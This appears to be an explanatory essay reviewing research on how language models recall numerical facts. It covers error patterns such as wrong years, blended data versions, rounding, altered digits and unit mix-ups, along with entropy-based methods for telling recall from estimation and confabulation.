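Research on non-numerical facts suggests how a model uses a date to choose between stored answers. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right answer is Real Madrid, or Juventus if the year is changed to 2020.

Copying the hidden state at the end of the player's name from a run about one year into a run about another raised the score of the first year's team, lowered that of the second year's, and barely changed the scores for other years. A general adjustment for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The year therefore changes how the model represents that particular player. The model also reads the year directly just before it answers, and it uses both routes for most questions.

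If the signal from the year is weak, a model could plausibly give a neighbouring year's answer. But Niwa and colleagues analysed only questions that the models answered correctly, so they did not observe such errors. Their four models also had only 7–8 billion parameters each.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied errors by testing four open models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as new chief executives and heads of state. In 4–10% of the questions for which a model could produce the newer name, it preferred the older name by default but switched when given a date. In a further test on those cases, starting the prompt with a date led the model to give the newer name 61–81% of the time. This rate doesn't apply to outdated answers in general, because the test included only cases where a date had already helped.

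A tester can try the same thing with revenue. If a model gives the 1996 figure for 1997, the tester can ask again, putting the date first and specifying the exact end of the fiscal year. If the model then gives 41,317, it had already stored the right figure.

Models can also confuse years that are further apart than adjacent ones. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) took facts that models almost always matched to the right dates and examined the few dates that led to errors. In 28% of cases, the date was more than a year outside the period when the fact was true, and in 9% it was at least three years outside. More distant cells are therefore worth including in the check, with a baseline that accounts for the longer list.

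### Errors in macroeconomic data

Blending and smoothing are harder to detect because they produce figures that appear in no table. The most detailed evidence comes from the Federal Reserve study in which Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the values of four US data series, quarter by quarter. The model dates from June 2024 and is far behind current ones, so its error rates are out of date, but the tests still apply.

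The prompts required the model to reason step by step and give a single number, estimating if it was unsure. The answers therefore mix recall with estimation by design. Crane and colleagues asked each question ten times, averaged the answers and compared them with the fully revised data. These are the typical errors (root mean square) in percentage points:

| Decade | GDP growth | Inflation | Unemployment | Industrial production growth |
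|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 4.37 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 3.68 | 1.46 | 0.36 | 13.45 |
| 1960s | 3.12 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 3.54 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 2.36 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 5.25 |
| 1990s | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2.60 |

The model's unemployment answers were very accurate. During the 2010s the rate fell by about 0.16 percentage points a quarter on average, so repeating the previous quarter's rate would have produced more than twice the model's error. But someone who remembered a few values a year and interpolated between them might do about as well.

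The answers on GDP look much more like smoothing. They followed recessions and recoveries but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. They also averaged 0.2–0.4 points too high in every decade from the 1980s. The answers on industrial production were worse, showing almost none of the quarterly variation.

Errors rose for all four series in roughly the year before the model's April 2024 knowledge cutoff, and about doubled for most. Crane and colleagues suggest that training text about those months was still sparse, since books and academic papers take time to appear.

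The request for reasoning may have made the model look worse than it was. When Kotawala added "Think step-by-step" to questions about the market return, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers within 0.25 points fell from 34% to 15%. Newer models also do better on inflation. When asked directly for inflation in each of 30 months, Claude Opus 4.7 was within 0.25 points every time, and Sonnet 4.6 was that close for 93% of the months it answered.

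#### Blending published versions

To test for blending, Crane and colleagues fitted the GDP answers for 1980–2019 to a weighted average of two published versions:

answer = w × revised growth + (1 − w) × first-release growth.

w was 0.59 when the prompt asked for revised growth and 0.34 when it asked for the first release. For a quarter with first-release growth of 2.0% and revised growth of 3.0%, the formula predicts answers of about 2.6% and 2.3%. Asking for one version moved the answer toward it but didn't remove the other version's influence.

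The formula requires the two weights to add up to one. In a version with a constant and unrestricted weights, the weights for revised growth were 0.52 on the revised figure and 0.34 on the first release. These add up to 0.86, so the answers moved less than the published data did. This version also fitted better, with a typical miss of 1.28 points instead of 1.40. The answers therefore appear to both blend the two figures and smooth them.

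When an answer falls between the first and final figures, the model may have blended them or recalled an intermediate version exactly. According to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), the US government revises each GDP observation about ten times on average. Comparing each answer with every published version would test for exact recall. Looking at the ten answers separately would also help distinguish blending from switching between versions.

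Only some series can reveal blending. *Forecasting in the Fog* finds that unemployment figures are revised about twice each, and that inflation figures change often but by very little. When the versions are nearly identical, it makes no practical difference which one a model recalls.

#### Leakage from the next quarter

Smoothing can also bring in information from after the date in the question. Crane and colleagues tested this by asking for first-release GDP growth and instructing the model not to use any data for later quarters. The test has three steps:

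1. Calculate the model's error, ε = actual growth − answer.
2. Calculate the surprise in the next quarter, ω = actual growth in that quarter − the growth that professional forecasters had expected.
3. Check whether ε is related to ω. If the model followed the instruction, the two should be unrelated, because nobody could have predicted the surprise. If a strong next quarter pulls the answer up, ε falls and the coefficient on ω is negative.

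A simple regression showed no such link. It appeared only when the researchers controlled for growth in the current and two previous quarters and for the forecast itself:

| Period | Coefficient on ω, no controls | Coefficient on ω, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–2024 | −0.035 | −0.015 |
| 1960–1989 | −0.109 | −0.268 (significant) |
| 1990–2024, without 2020 | −0.030 | −0.164 (significant) |

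With controls, a one-point upward surprise in the next quarter was associated with an answer about 0.27 points higher in the earlier period and 0.16 points higher in the later one. The result for 1960–2024 includes the pandemic, when annualized growth was about −33% in one quarter and +33% in the next, and those two quarters can easily have more influence on the estimate than all the others.

The other coefficients suggest why controls matter. For 1960–1989, each extra point of growth in a quarter raised the model's answer for that quarter by only about 0.23 points, other things equal. Most of the model's error came from missing these swings in growth. Without controls, the swings would hide a small effect from the following quarter.

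Crane and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. They would expect a link even without controls if the model mainly averaged neighbouring quarters. The test also assumes that professional forecasters made good use of the available information. Blending could also contribute, because a model that mixes in revised data will appear to be looking ahead if strong growth in the next quarter tends to go with upward revisions to the current one.

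#### Dates from a rule

In the same study, Crane and colleagues asked the model, for each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, which monthly data had already come out. The US employment report usually appears on the first Friday of the month, but the report for December 2014 came out a week later, on 9 January 2015. The model confidently placed it too early, a near miss that almost certainly came from applying the usual schedule.

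For any single series, fewer than 7% of days had a majority of answers that cited unpublished data. But 20% of days had such a majority for at least one of the 13 series, because the errors for different series fell on different days.

### Rounding

A rounded answer is stronger evidence of recall when it keeps more digits. Suppose Company A's revenue was about $41.3 million, and guesses at it have a standard deviation of $6.2 million. About 0.6% of guesses would round to "$41.3 million", about 6% to "$41 million" at the nearest million, and more than half to "$40 million" at the nearest ten million. Frequent matches to three digits therefore suggest recall, perhaps from news reports, while "$40 million" fits recall and estimation equally well.

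Models often give round numbers when they have nothing to recall. *One Size Fits None* (2026) had models recommend how to divide an investment portfolio. Without web search, 89–100% of the percentages were multiples of five, compared with 20% if all whole percentages were equally likely. A tester can ask for the revenues of invented companies and see how often a model gives round figures. If it rounds much less for real companies, its unrounded figures for them are worth checking for recall.

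A figure that isn't round may still be made up. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), instruction-tuned models asked to choose any number from a range strongly avoided multiples of ten, while base models, which hadn't had that later training, did not. An answer of 41,317 looks more like a recorded figure than 40,000 does, but the model may have chosen untidy digits because they look natural, so they are evidence of recall only if they match a real figure.

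### Altered digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that language models' wrong answers to arithmetic problems are often close to the right answer in digits but not in size. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one incorrect digit, often not the last.

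Simple decoders trained to read each digit separately from the models' hidden states recovered the whole number about 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. Decoders trained to read the number as a single value succeeded less than 1% of the time. Changing one digit's representation inside Llama changed that digit in the output exactly as intended in 10–15% of attempts, and about half of the results came close.

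Later work shows that models also represent size. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) accounted for wave-like patterns in several open models' input embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token, and could then read whole values from them almost perfectly. The earlier failure may therefore have been partly due to the decoder. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar pairs of whole numbers were. The ratings reflected both the difference in size and the number of digit changes needed to turn one number into the other.

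These studies concern arithmetic and number representations, not recall of statistics. They make it plausible that a model could recall 41,317 with one digit wrong, but they don't show how often that happens.

Counting answers that are wrong in exactly one digit is a poor test for small numbers. Suppose a player had 143 rebounds and guesses are centred on 143 with a standard deviation of 20. About a quarter of the guesses will differ from 143 in exactly one digit, mostly because every other number from 140 to 149 differs only in the last digit.

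The last digit is more useful. If the true last digits are evenly spread, only 10% of wrong estimates should match them, even if the estimates are close in size. A 30% match rate across several hundred wrong answers would be good evidence of stored digits. For revenue in thousands, only 0.1% of wrong estimates should match the last three digits, so 43,317, which matches them, is stronger evidence of stored digits than 41,402, although it is further from the true figure.

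Errors may also affect several digits at once. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so it may write the "317" in 41,317 as one token and replace all three digits together. Mistral 7B uses one token per digit. Tests for altered digits should therefore also compare whole tokens.

#### A bias towards small digits

Models also produce small digits too often. Under Benford's law, which many kinds of real data roughly follow, the probability that a number starts with digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar pattern in OLMo 2's pretraining text.

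They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained all ten digits equally often. In Mistral 7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and 8 and 9 were rare. The bias was stronger at the first wrong digit of each incorrect answer. This suggests that models fall back on common digits when they are unsure.

Switching off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1 corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers, depending on the model and task. It also made some correct answers wrong, so overall accuracy rose or fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. Shao and colleagues don't claim to have shown that digit frequencies in the training text cause the bias, and they tested only models with 7–9 billion parameters.

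This bias is easier to detect in a revenue's later digits than in its first. Many real revenues start with 1, so a wrong answer that starts with 1 isn't suspicious. The later digits of real revenues are spread almost evenly, so if wrong answers contain too many small digits in the last three places, the model probably made those digits up. An answer of 41,121 might then combine a good idea of the company's size with three invented digits.

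### Wrong units and definitions

Some answers are wrong only because they use a different measure. Kotawala asked Claude Opus 4.7 for the average US temperature in each of 30 months. Four answers were tiny, such as "+2.1" for September 1998 and "−1.8" for August 2004. The US weather agency also publishes each month's difference from the twentieth-century average, and these four answers were consistent with that series.

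Counting the four "wrong" answers, which gave differences from the average, as temperatures produced a correlation of 0.45 with the truth and an average error of 9.2°F. Without them, the correlation was 0.995 and the average error 1.1°F. The high correlation is weak evidence of recall, because anyone who knows that July is hot and January is cold could also achieve one. Only 35% of the remaining answers were within half a degree. The four "wrong" answers may be better evidence of recall, since knowing the season doesn't help anyone guess a difference from the average.

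Conversion errors are easy to check. An answer exactly 1,000 times too large has a misplaced unit, and one in the wrong currency should be off by that year's exchange rate. To check for a wrong definition, the tester compares the answer with related published figures, such as net income when the question asked for revenue, or defensive rebounds when it asked for total rebounds. As with neighbouring cells, these comparisons need a baseline for how often matches occur by chance. A match to 82 defensive rebounds could easily be luck, but a match to a five-digit income figure probably isn't.

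### Assigning wrong answers to a cause

Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers about small companies' 1997 revenues, with the invented counts below. The expected numbers come from guesses with a standard deviation of 15%. In the last two rows, they apply only to the 146 answers that match no other pattern.

| Pattern | Answers | Expected from guessing | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
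| Exact revenue for 1996 or 1998 | 24 | 0.03 | Recall with the wrong year |
| Exact restated revenue for 1997 | 9 | 0.01 | Recall of another version |
| Last three digits right, an earlier one wrong | 6 | 0.2 | Partial recall or a mislearned value |
| True revenue rounded to the nearest million | 15 | up to 13 | Cannot be assigned |
| Within 15% of the truth, no other match | 97 | 100 | Estimation |
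| Further off, no other match | 49 | 46 | Estimation |

The 39 answers in the first three rows are very hard to explain without stored figures, but telling partial recall from mislearned values would require a search of the training text. The last two rows fit estimation well, but they don't prove that the model had stored nothing about those companies. In Kotawala's experiment, a model often wrote the wrong value even though it ranked the true one first.

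Blends and smoothed values would also fall in the last two rows. Across hundreds of cells, a regression like the one for GDP could show that the answers lean towards restated figures or neighbouring years, but not whether one answer, such as 38,610, was a blend of two stored revenues or a guess.

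## Token probabilities, repeated answers and matched series

If a model gives Company A's revenue as 38,610, a tester can't tell from the answer alone whether that figure had nearly all of the probability or was one of hundreds that were about equally likely. Token probabilities show this directly, and repeated answers approximate it. The tester can also ask the same question about a closely matched series to control for the model's general skill at producing plausible figures.

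### Entropy over the first tokens

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The result is in bits. It is 0 if one token has all the probability, 1 if two tokens have 50% each, and 3 if eight tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a tester asks for a monthly stock return, and the true figure is −3.12%. The model writes a sign, then the whole-number part, then the decimals. The table compares two invented distributions for the first two tokens:

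| | Peaked | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | minus 99%, plus 1% | minus 60%, plus 40% |
| Entropy of the sign | 0.08 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Whole number | 3: 97%; 2, 4 and 5: 1% each | 0: 30%; 1: 25%; 2: 20%; 3: 15%; 4: 10% |
| Entropy of the whole number | 0.24 bits | 2.23 bits |
| Average | 0.16 bits | 1.60 bits |

For the peaked whole number, the sum is 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, which is 0.24.

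Kotawala made this calculation for GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's interface reports the probabilities of the most likely tokens and Anthropic's does not. For each of the first two tokens in an answer, the calculation used the five most likely candidates and grouped all others as a sixth. Kotawala asked 30 questions about each of three subjects: the US stock market's return above Treasury bills, a related series on company profitability that the model recalls poorly, and invented series.

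| Series | Mean entropy | Median entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Market return | 0.21 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Profitability series | 0.78 bits | 0.83 bits |
| Invented series | 1.14 bits | 1.21 bits |

GPT-5.4 almost always gives a figure for an invented series, and the figure looks just like a real return. Entropy can distinguish the groups even though the text can't. Still, 1.14 bits per token is equivalent to choosing between only 2.2 equally likely tokens, so a model can confabulate with a fairly peaked distribution.

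Low entropy doesn't prove exact recall either. The first two tokens probably cover only the sign and the whole number, so a model that recalled the S&P 500 falling by 3.3% that month would show equally low entropy. A series that hardly varies can also produce low entropy without any recall. If it's widely known that unemployment was about 4% in a given year, the first token is easy to guess.

That second problem strengthens the market result, because the profitability series varies only about half as much as the market return. A model that had stored neither should therefore show lower entropy on profitability, but GPT-5.4 showed much higher entropy. The evidence is limited to 90 questions to one model, and the averages don't show how far the three groups overlap, so they give no threshold for judging a single answer.

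### Semantic entropy

Token entropy can mislead when one answer has several wordings. "$41.3 million" and "Revenue was $41.3 million" start with different tokens, so a model that is certain of the figure can still look uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by calculating entropy over meanings, in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. Another language model judges this.
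3. Calculate −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

When token probabilities are available, P(c) is the total probability of the answers in the group, scaled so that the groups' probabilities add up to 1. Otherwise, it is the share of the ten answers that fall in the group. The simpler version worked about as well, and it needs only text, so testers can use it on any closed model.

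Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by calculating how often a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Across six open models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691. The models date from 2023, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method works on current ones.

It can also check longer texts. The researchers tested it on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. They split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. A tester could check each statistic in a paragraph about a reserve player's career the same way.

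#### Grouping numbers

The grouping step needs changes for numbers. In one example, a model said a British broadcaster launched its digital service "in 1998" in one attempt and "on 1 October 1998" in others. The method put these answers in different groups and so flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Answers about revenue would often cause this problem, since a model may write $41.3 million in one attempt and 41,317 thousand in the next.

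Allowing a tolerance can make the entropy depend on the order of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with one member of each group. This works for meanings, because if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. With a tolerance of $0.5 million, 40.9 matches 41.3 and 41.3 matches 41.7, but 40.9 doesn't match 41.7. The three answers form one group with an entropy of 0 if 41.3 comes first, but two groups with an entropy of 0.92 bits if 40.9 comes first.

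Converting every answer to the same unit, rounding it to the same precision and grouping only identical figures is safer. Rounding will occasionally split two close answers, such as 41.34 and 41.36, but the groups no longer depend on the order of the answers. The table applies this method to invented answers about Company A's 1997 revenue, which was $41.3 million, and also gives the range of the answers.

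| Probable origin | Ten answers, in $ million | Entropy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, with one slip to 1996 | 41.3 nine times, 36.2 once | 0.47 bits | 5.1 |
| Estimation | 38.5, 39.0, 39.5, 40.0 three times, 40.5, 41.0 twice, 42.0 | 2.65 bits | 3.5 |
| Confabulation | ten different figures from 12.4 to 85.0 | 3.32 bits | 72.6 |
| Confabulation with a favourite figure | 27.6 ten times | 0 bits | 0 |
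| Mislearned value | 43.1 ten times | 0 bits | 0 |

Entropy distinguishes recall from estimation here, and the range of the answers distinguishes estimation from the scattered confabulation. With a grouping tolerance of 10%, all the estimates would fall into one group, so the model would seem to be recalling a stored figure.

#### Stable answers that are wrong

The last two rows show the main failure of these methods. If a model gives the same wrong figure every time, its answers have the same entropy as if the figure were right.

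Kotawala's repeated questions show that a model's answers can be much more stable than accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the market return for 88 months, twice each, at temperature 1. The two answers were within 0.25 percentage points of each other in 93% of the pairs compared, and differed by 0.06 points on average. Yet only 38% of the answers were within 0.25 points of the true return. So for roughly half of the months, Sonnet must have given two answers that agreed with each other but were wrong.

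Disagreement between repeated answers is more informative than agreement. If ten answers are scattered between 12.4 and 85.0, the model is almost certainly not recalling the figure. The model may still have stored it, since in Kotawala's controlled experiment a small model often ranked the true value first without writing it.

### The market return and its siblings

The market return is one of the *Fama–French factors*, monthly series that the economist Kenneth French publishes on a university website. Each of the others is the return on one group of shares minus the return on another. For example, the size series compares small companies with large ones, and the profitability series compares high-profit companies with low-profit ones.

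Kotawala scored the models' answers on four measures because each has a weakness that the others help cover. The first three rows below are calculations for imaginary guessers, based on a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The Claude rows combine three samples of 40 months each, except for the average errors, which come from single samples.

| Source of the answers | Correlation | Average error | Within 0.25 points | Right sign |
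|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers +0.5% | none | 3.6 points | 4% | about 60% |
| Knows the direction, always answers +3% or −3% | 0.80 | 2.1 points | 7% | 100% |
| Recalls the S&P 500 return and uses that | 0.99 | 0.5 points | 31% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.77 points | 35% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 0.29 points | 60% | 97% |

Someone who knew only whether the market rose or fell would reach a correlation of 0.80, so a high correlation alone is weak evidence of exact recall. Judging by both the average errors and the shares of close answers, Sonnet may have been working from the S&P 500, but Opus probably wasn't.

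GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.94, with 48% of its answers within 0.25 points and 89% with the right sign. It was very close more often than Sonnet, but it also got the sign wrong more often. This suggests that GPT-5.4 recalls many months almost exactly and is far off on others, while Sonnet is usually close but not exact. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a correlation of only 0.57.

The sibling series test whether these results reflect only a talent for plausible returns. The questions have the same form and cover the same period, and the values come from the same publisher, but the models did much worse:

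| Model | Market | Size | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.57 | −0.02 | −0.13 |

These are correlations over three samples. In single samples covering all five siblings, no model got more than 15% of its answers within 0.25 points. GPT-5.4 reached 15% on profitability, with six answers out of 40. That series varies by only about 2.2 points a month, which makes the chance rate about 9%, so luck could easily explain the result. Siblings make a fair comparison only if the tester calculates a chance rate for each one.

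General fluency with financial figures can't explain why the models do so well only on the market series. They more likely learned the market return from the many texts that report how shares performed each month than from French's table. That table lists the market, size and value returns side by side, so a model that had memorized its rows should recall all three.

Another test by Kotawala supports this explanation. When the question described the US market's return above Treasury bills without mentioning Fama and French, Opus got 68% of its answers within 0.25 points, the same as with the name in a single sample of 40 months. GPT-5.4 got 33% without the name and 35% with it. Sonnet fell from 34% to 20% without the name and answered only 62% of the questions, so the name mattered more for that model.

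Different samples of 40 months can give quite different results. GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.70 in one sample and between 0.90 and 0.96 in three others, while Haiku's ranged from 0.24 to 0.74. Kotawala is the study's only author, but the raw responses are public, so others can check the scoring.

#### Fourteen recent months

For January 2025 to February 2026, Kotawala reports correlations of 0.99 for Opus, from only eight answers, and 0.98 for Sonnet, from only three. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at 0.98 or higher about 6% of the time. Four of Opus's eight answers were within 0.25 points, which is harder to attribute to luck.

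These months are therefore not a clean control. Kotawala doesn't assume an exact cutoff for either model, and Opus's close answers suggest that its training data extended into the period. Refusals don't mark the cutoff exactly either. Sonnet declined questions about months from April 2025 onwards while giving July 2025 as its knowledge cutoff.

#### Choosing between two months

Sonnet did surprisingly badly when Kotawala named two months and asked which had the higher market return. When forced to choose, it was right for 55% of 60 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 68%, so it may have been guessing. If someone had compared Sonnet's own figures for the two months instead, the higher one would have been right about 94% of the time. (For a correlation r between answers and truth, the expected share is 1 − arccos(r)/π.)

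The prompt allowed only the name of a month as the answer, so the model couldn't write down the two returns before comparing them. Kotawala suggests that the model can retrieve one value at a time but can't compare two within a single step. This result comes from one model, but it is a reason for caution with tests that ask which of two counties is richer or which of two players had more rebounds. A model that fails such a question may still have stored the figures.

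### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues examined the gap between storage and recall more fully, using facts from Wikipedia. They call a fact *encoded*, or stored, if the model can usually supply it when given the article's text, and *known* if the model usually answers all four plain questions about it correctly. They asked the plain questions with and without *thinking*, meaning reasoning text the model writes before it answers. They always tested storage without thinking, so that a model couldn't work out a fact it hadn't stored.

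Combining these results gives each fact one of five profiles:

| Model | Not stored, not known | Stored, never recalled | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Known but not stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
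| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All of these models date from 2025. The smallest failed mostly because it lacked the knowledge, while each of the three largest had stored most of the facts it failed to produce.

The order of the question also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the article, and 74% when the question reversed that order, as in asking which band played its first gig at a given club. When given four options, it did better on the reversed questions (91% versus 86%). So the model had stored the link in a form that let it recognize the answer but not always produce it.

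#### Were rare facts never learned?

Kandpal, Mallen and others found that models do badly on facts their training text seldom mentions, and researchers have usually concluded that the models never stored those facts. Calderon and colleagues argue that leading models have stored many rare facts but can't retrieve them.

Their data give a rough estimate of how much of the drop in recall on obscure facts comes from missing storage. For facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, GPT-5 had stored 98.4% and directly recalled 77.8% of those, or 76.6% overall. For the least-viewed fifth, it had stored 90.7% and recalled 52.9% of those, or 48.0% overall. Of the 28.6-point drop, 7.7 points, or about a quarter, come from facts that the model hadn't stored, and 20.9 come from facts that it had stored but didn't recall. For GPT-5.2, whose storage rate fell from 97.6% to 83.8%, missing storage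 accounts for nearly half of the drop, so the conclusion depends on the model.

It also depends on the kind of fact. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not generalize beyond Wikipedia, and only about 3% of the answers in their set (around 60) are numbers. It is still unknown whether the findings hold for obscure statistics outside Wikipedia.

Someone could profile statistics in the same way, with three changes. Reversed questions would have to be dropped, because several players may have had 143 rebounds in a season. The storage test would need a control, because the text before a revenue figure often gives the previous year's revenue and the growth rate, and a model could calculate the answer from those. Testing the model on figures published after its knowledge cutoff could show how often that happens. Finally, an answer should have to match exactly to count as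 stored or known, because many good estimates would pass both tests with a 10% tolerance.

### Whether reasoning helps recall

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least-viewed pages and 11.3 points for the most-viewed. Models trained to reason also gave the correct answer more consistently with thinking than without it, so their success didn't come merely from more varied guesses.

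Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning would help with a question that needs no working out. They used models that can run with reasoning on or off. On two sets of short factual questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 20.6% to 27.9% and from 45.7% to 56.9%. They found two mechanisms:

- **Extra computation.** The researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still reached 26.2% and 55.4%, so most of the gain in single answers needed no meaningful content. More filler helped only up to a point. On one set, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.
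- **Related facts.** Without reasoning, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings and got the answer right. The researchers then removed the statement that identified the tenth king, supplied the rest of the list and switched reasoning off, and the model still answered correctly.

Related facts that a model recalls while reasoning can also mislead it. When every fact that Gekhman and colleagues could check in the reasoning was true, 41.4% of final answers on the first set were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts, but a difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

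Kotawala found the opposite effect on market returns. Adding "Think step-by-step" to the question cut Sonnet's correlation from 0.98 to 0.78 and more than halved the share of very close answers. The error was larger with reasoning in 54 of the 73 months that had both kinds of answer. Haiku's results are less clear. Its share of close answers fell from 17% to 10%, but its correlation hardly changed.

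The prompt may explain some of this. It included instructions to think step by step and then answer with a percentage "and nothing else", and it limited responses to 384 tokens. A program also had to pick the final answer out of text that could contain several returns. But the words "think step-by-step" aren't harmful in themselves. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that this cue slightly improved four reasoning models' recall of general facts. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the improvements were 1.1% and 1.3% on two question sets.

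The studies also count success differently. Calderon and colleagues treat a fact as known if a model succeeds either with or without thinking. They note that some facts become unknown when thinking is on, but their profiles don't show those losses. Sonnet already recalled or closely estimated most market returns, so it had less to gain from reasoning and more to lose. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gekhman and colleagues found a net gain in ordinary accuracy.

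The most plausible reason is that related facts help a model recall names more than numbers. Listing nine kings helps it recall the tenth, but remembering that shares fell in a month because of a banking crisis only helps it estimate a fall of about 3%, not recall the exact figure of −3.12%. Reasoning may therefore replace a recalled figure with an estimate, and any false figure the model writes along the way can make the estimate worse. Crane and colleagues' prompts for economic growth also required reasoning, and the answers missed many of the quarterly swings. No one has tested this explanation directly.

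A test would ask for the same several hundred returns or rebound totals three ways: directly, after filler text, and after real reasoning with no tight limit on length. If filler raised the number of exact matches and real reasoning lowered it, the content of the reasoning would explain the drop. If both raised it, the trouble in Kotawala's test probably came from the prompt. The tester should also count how many answers change from exact to close, since a switch from recall to estimation would produce that change.
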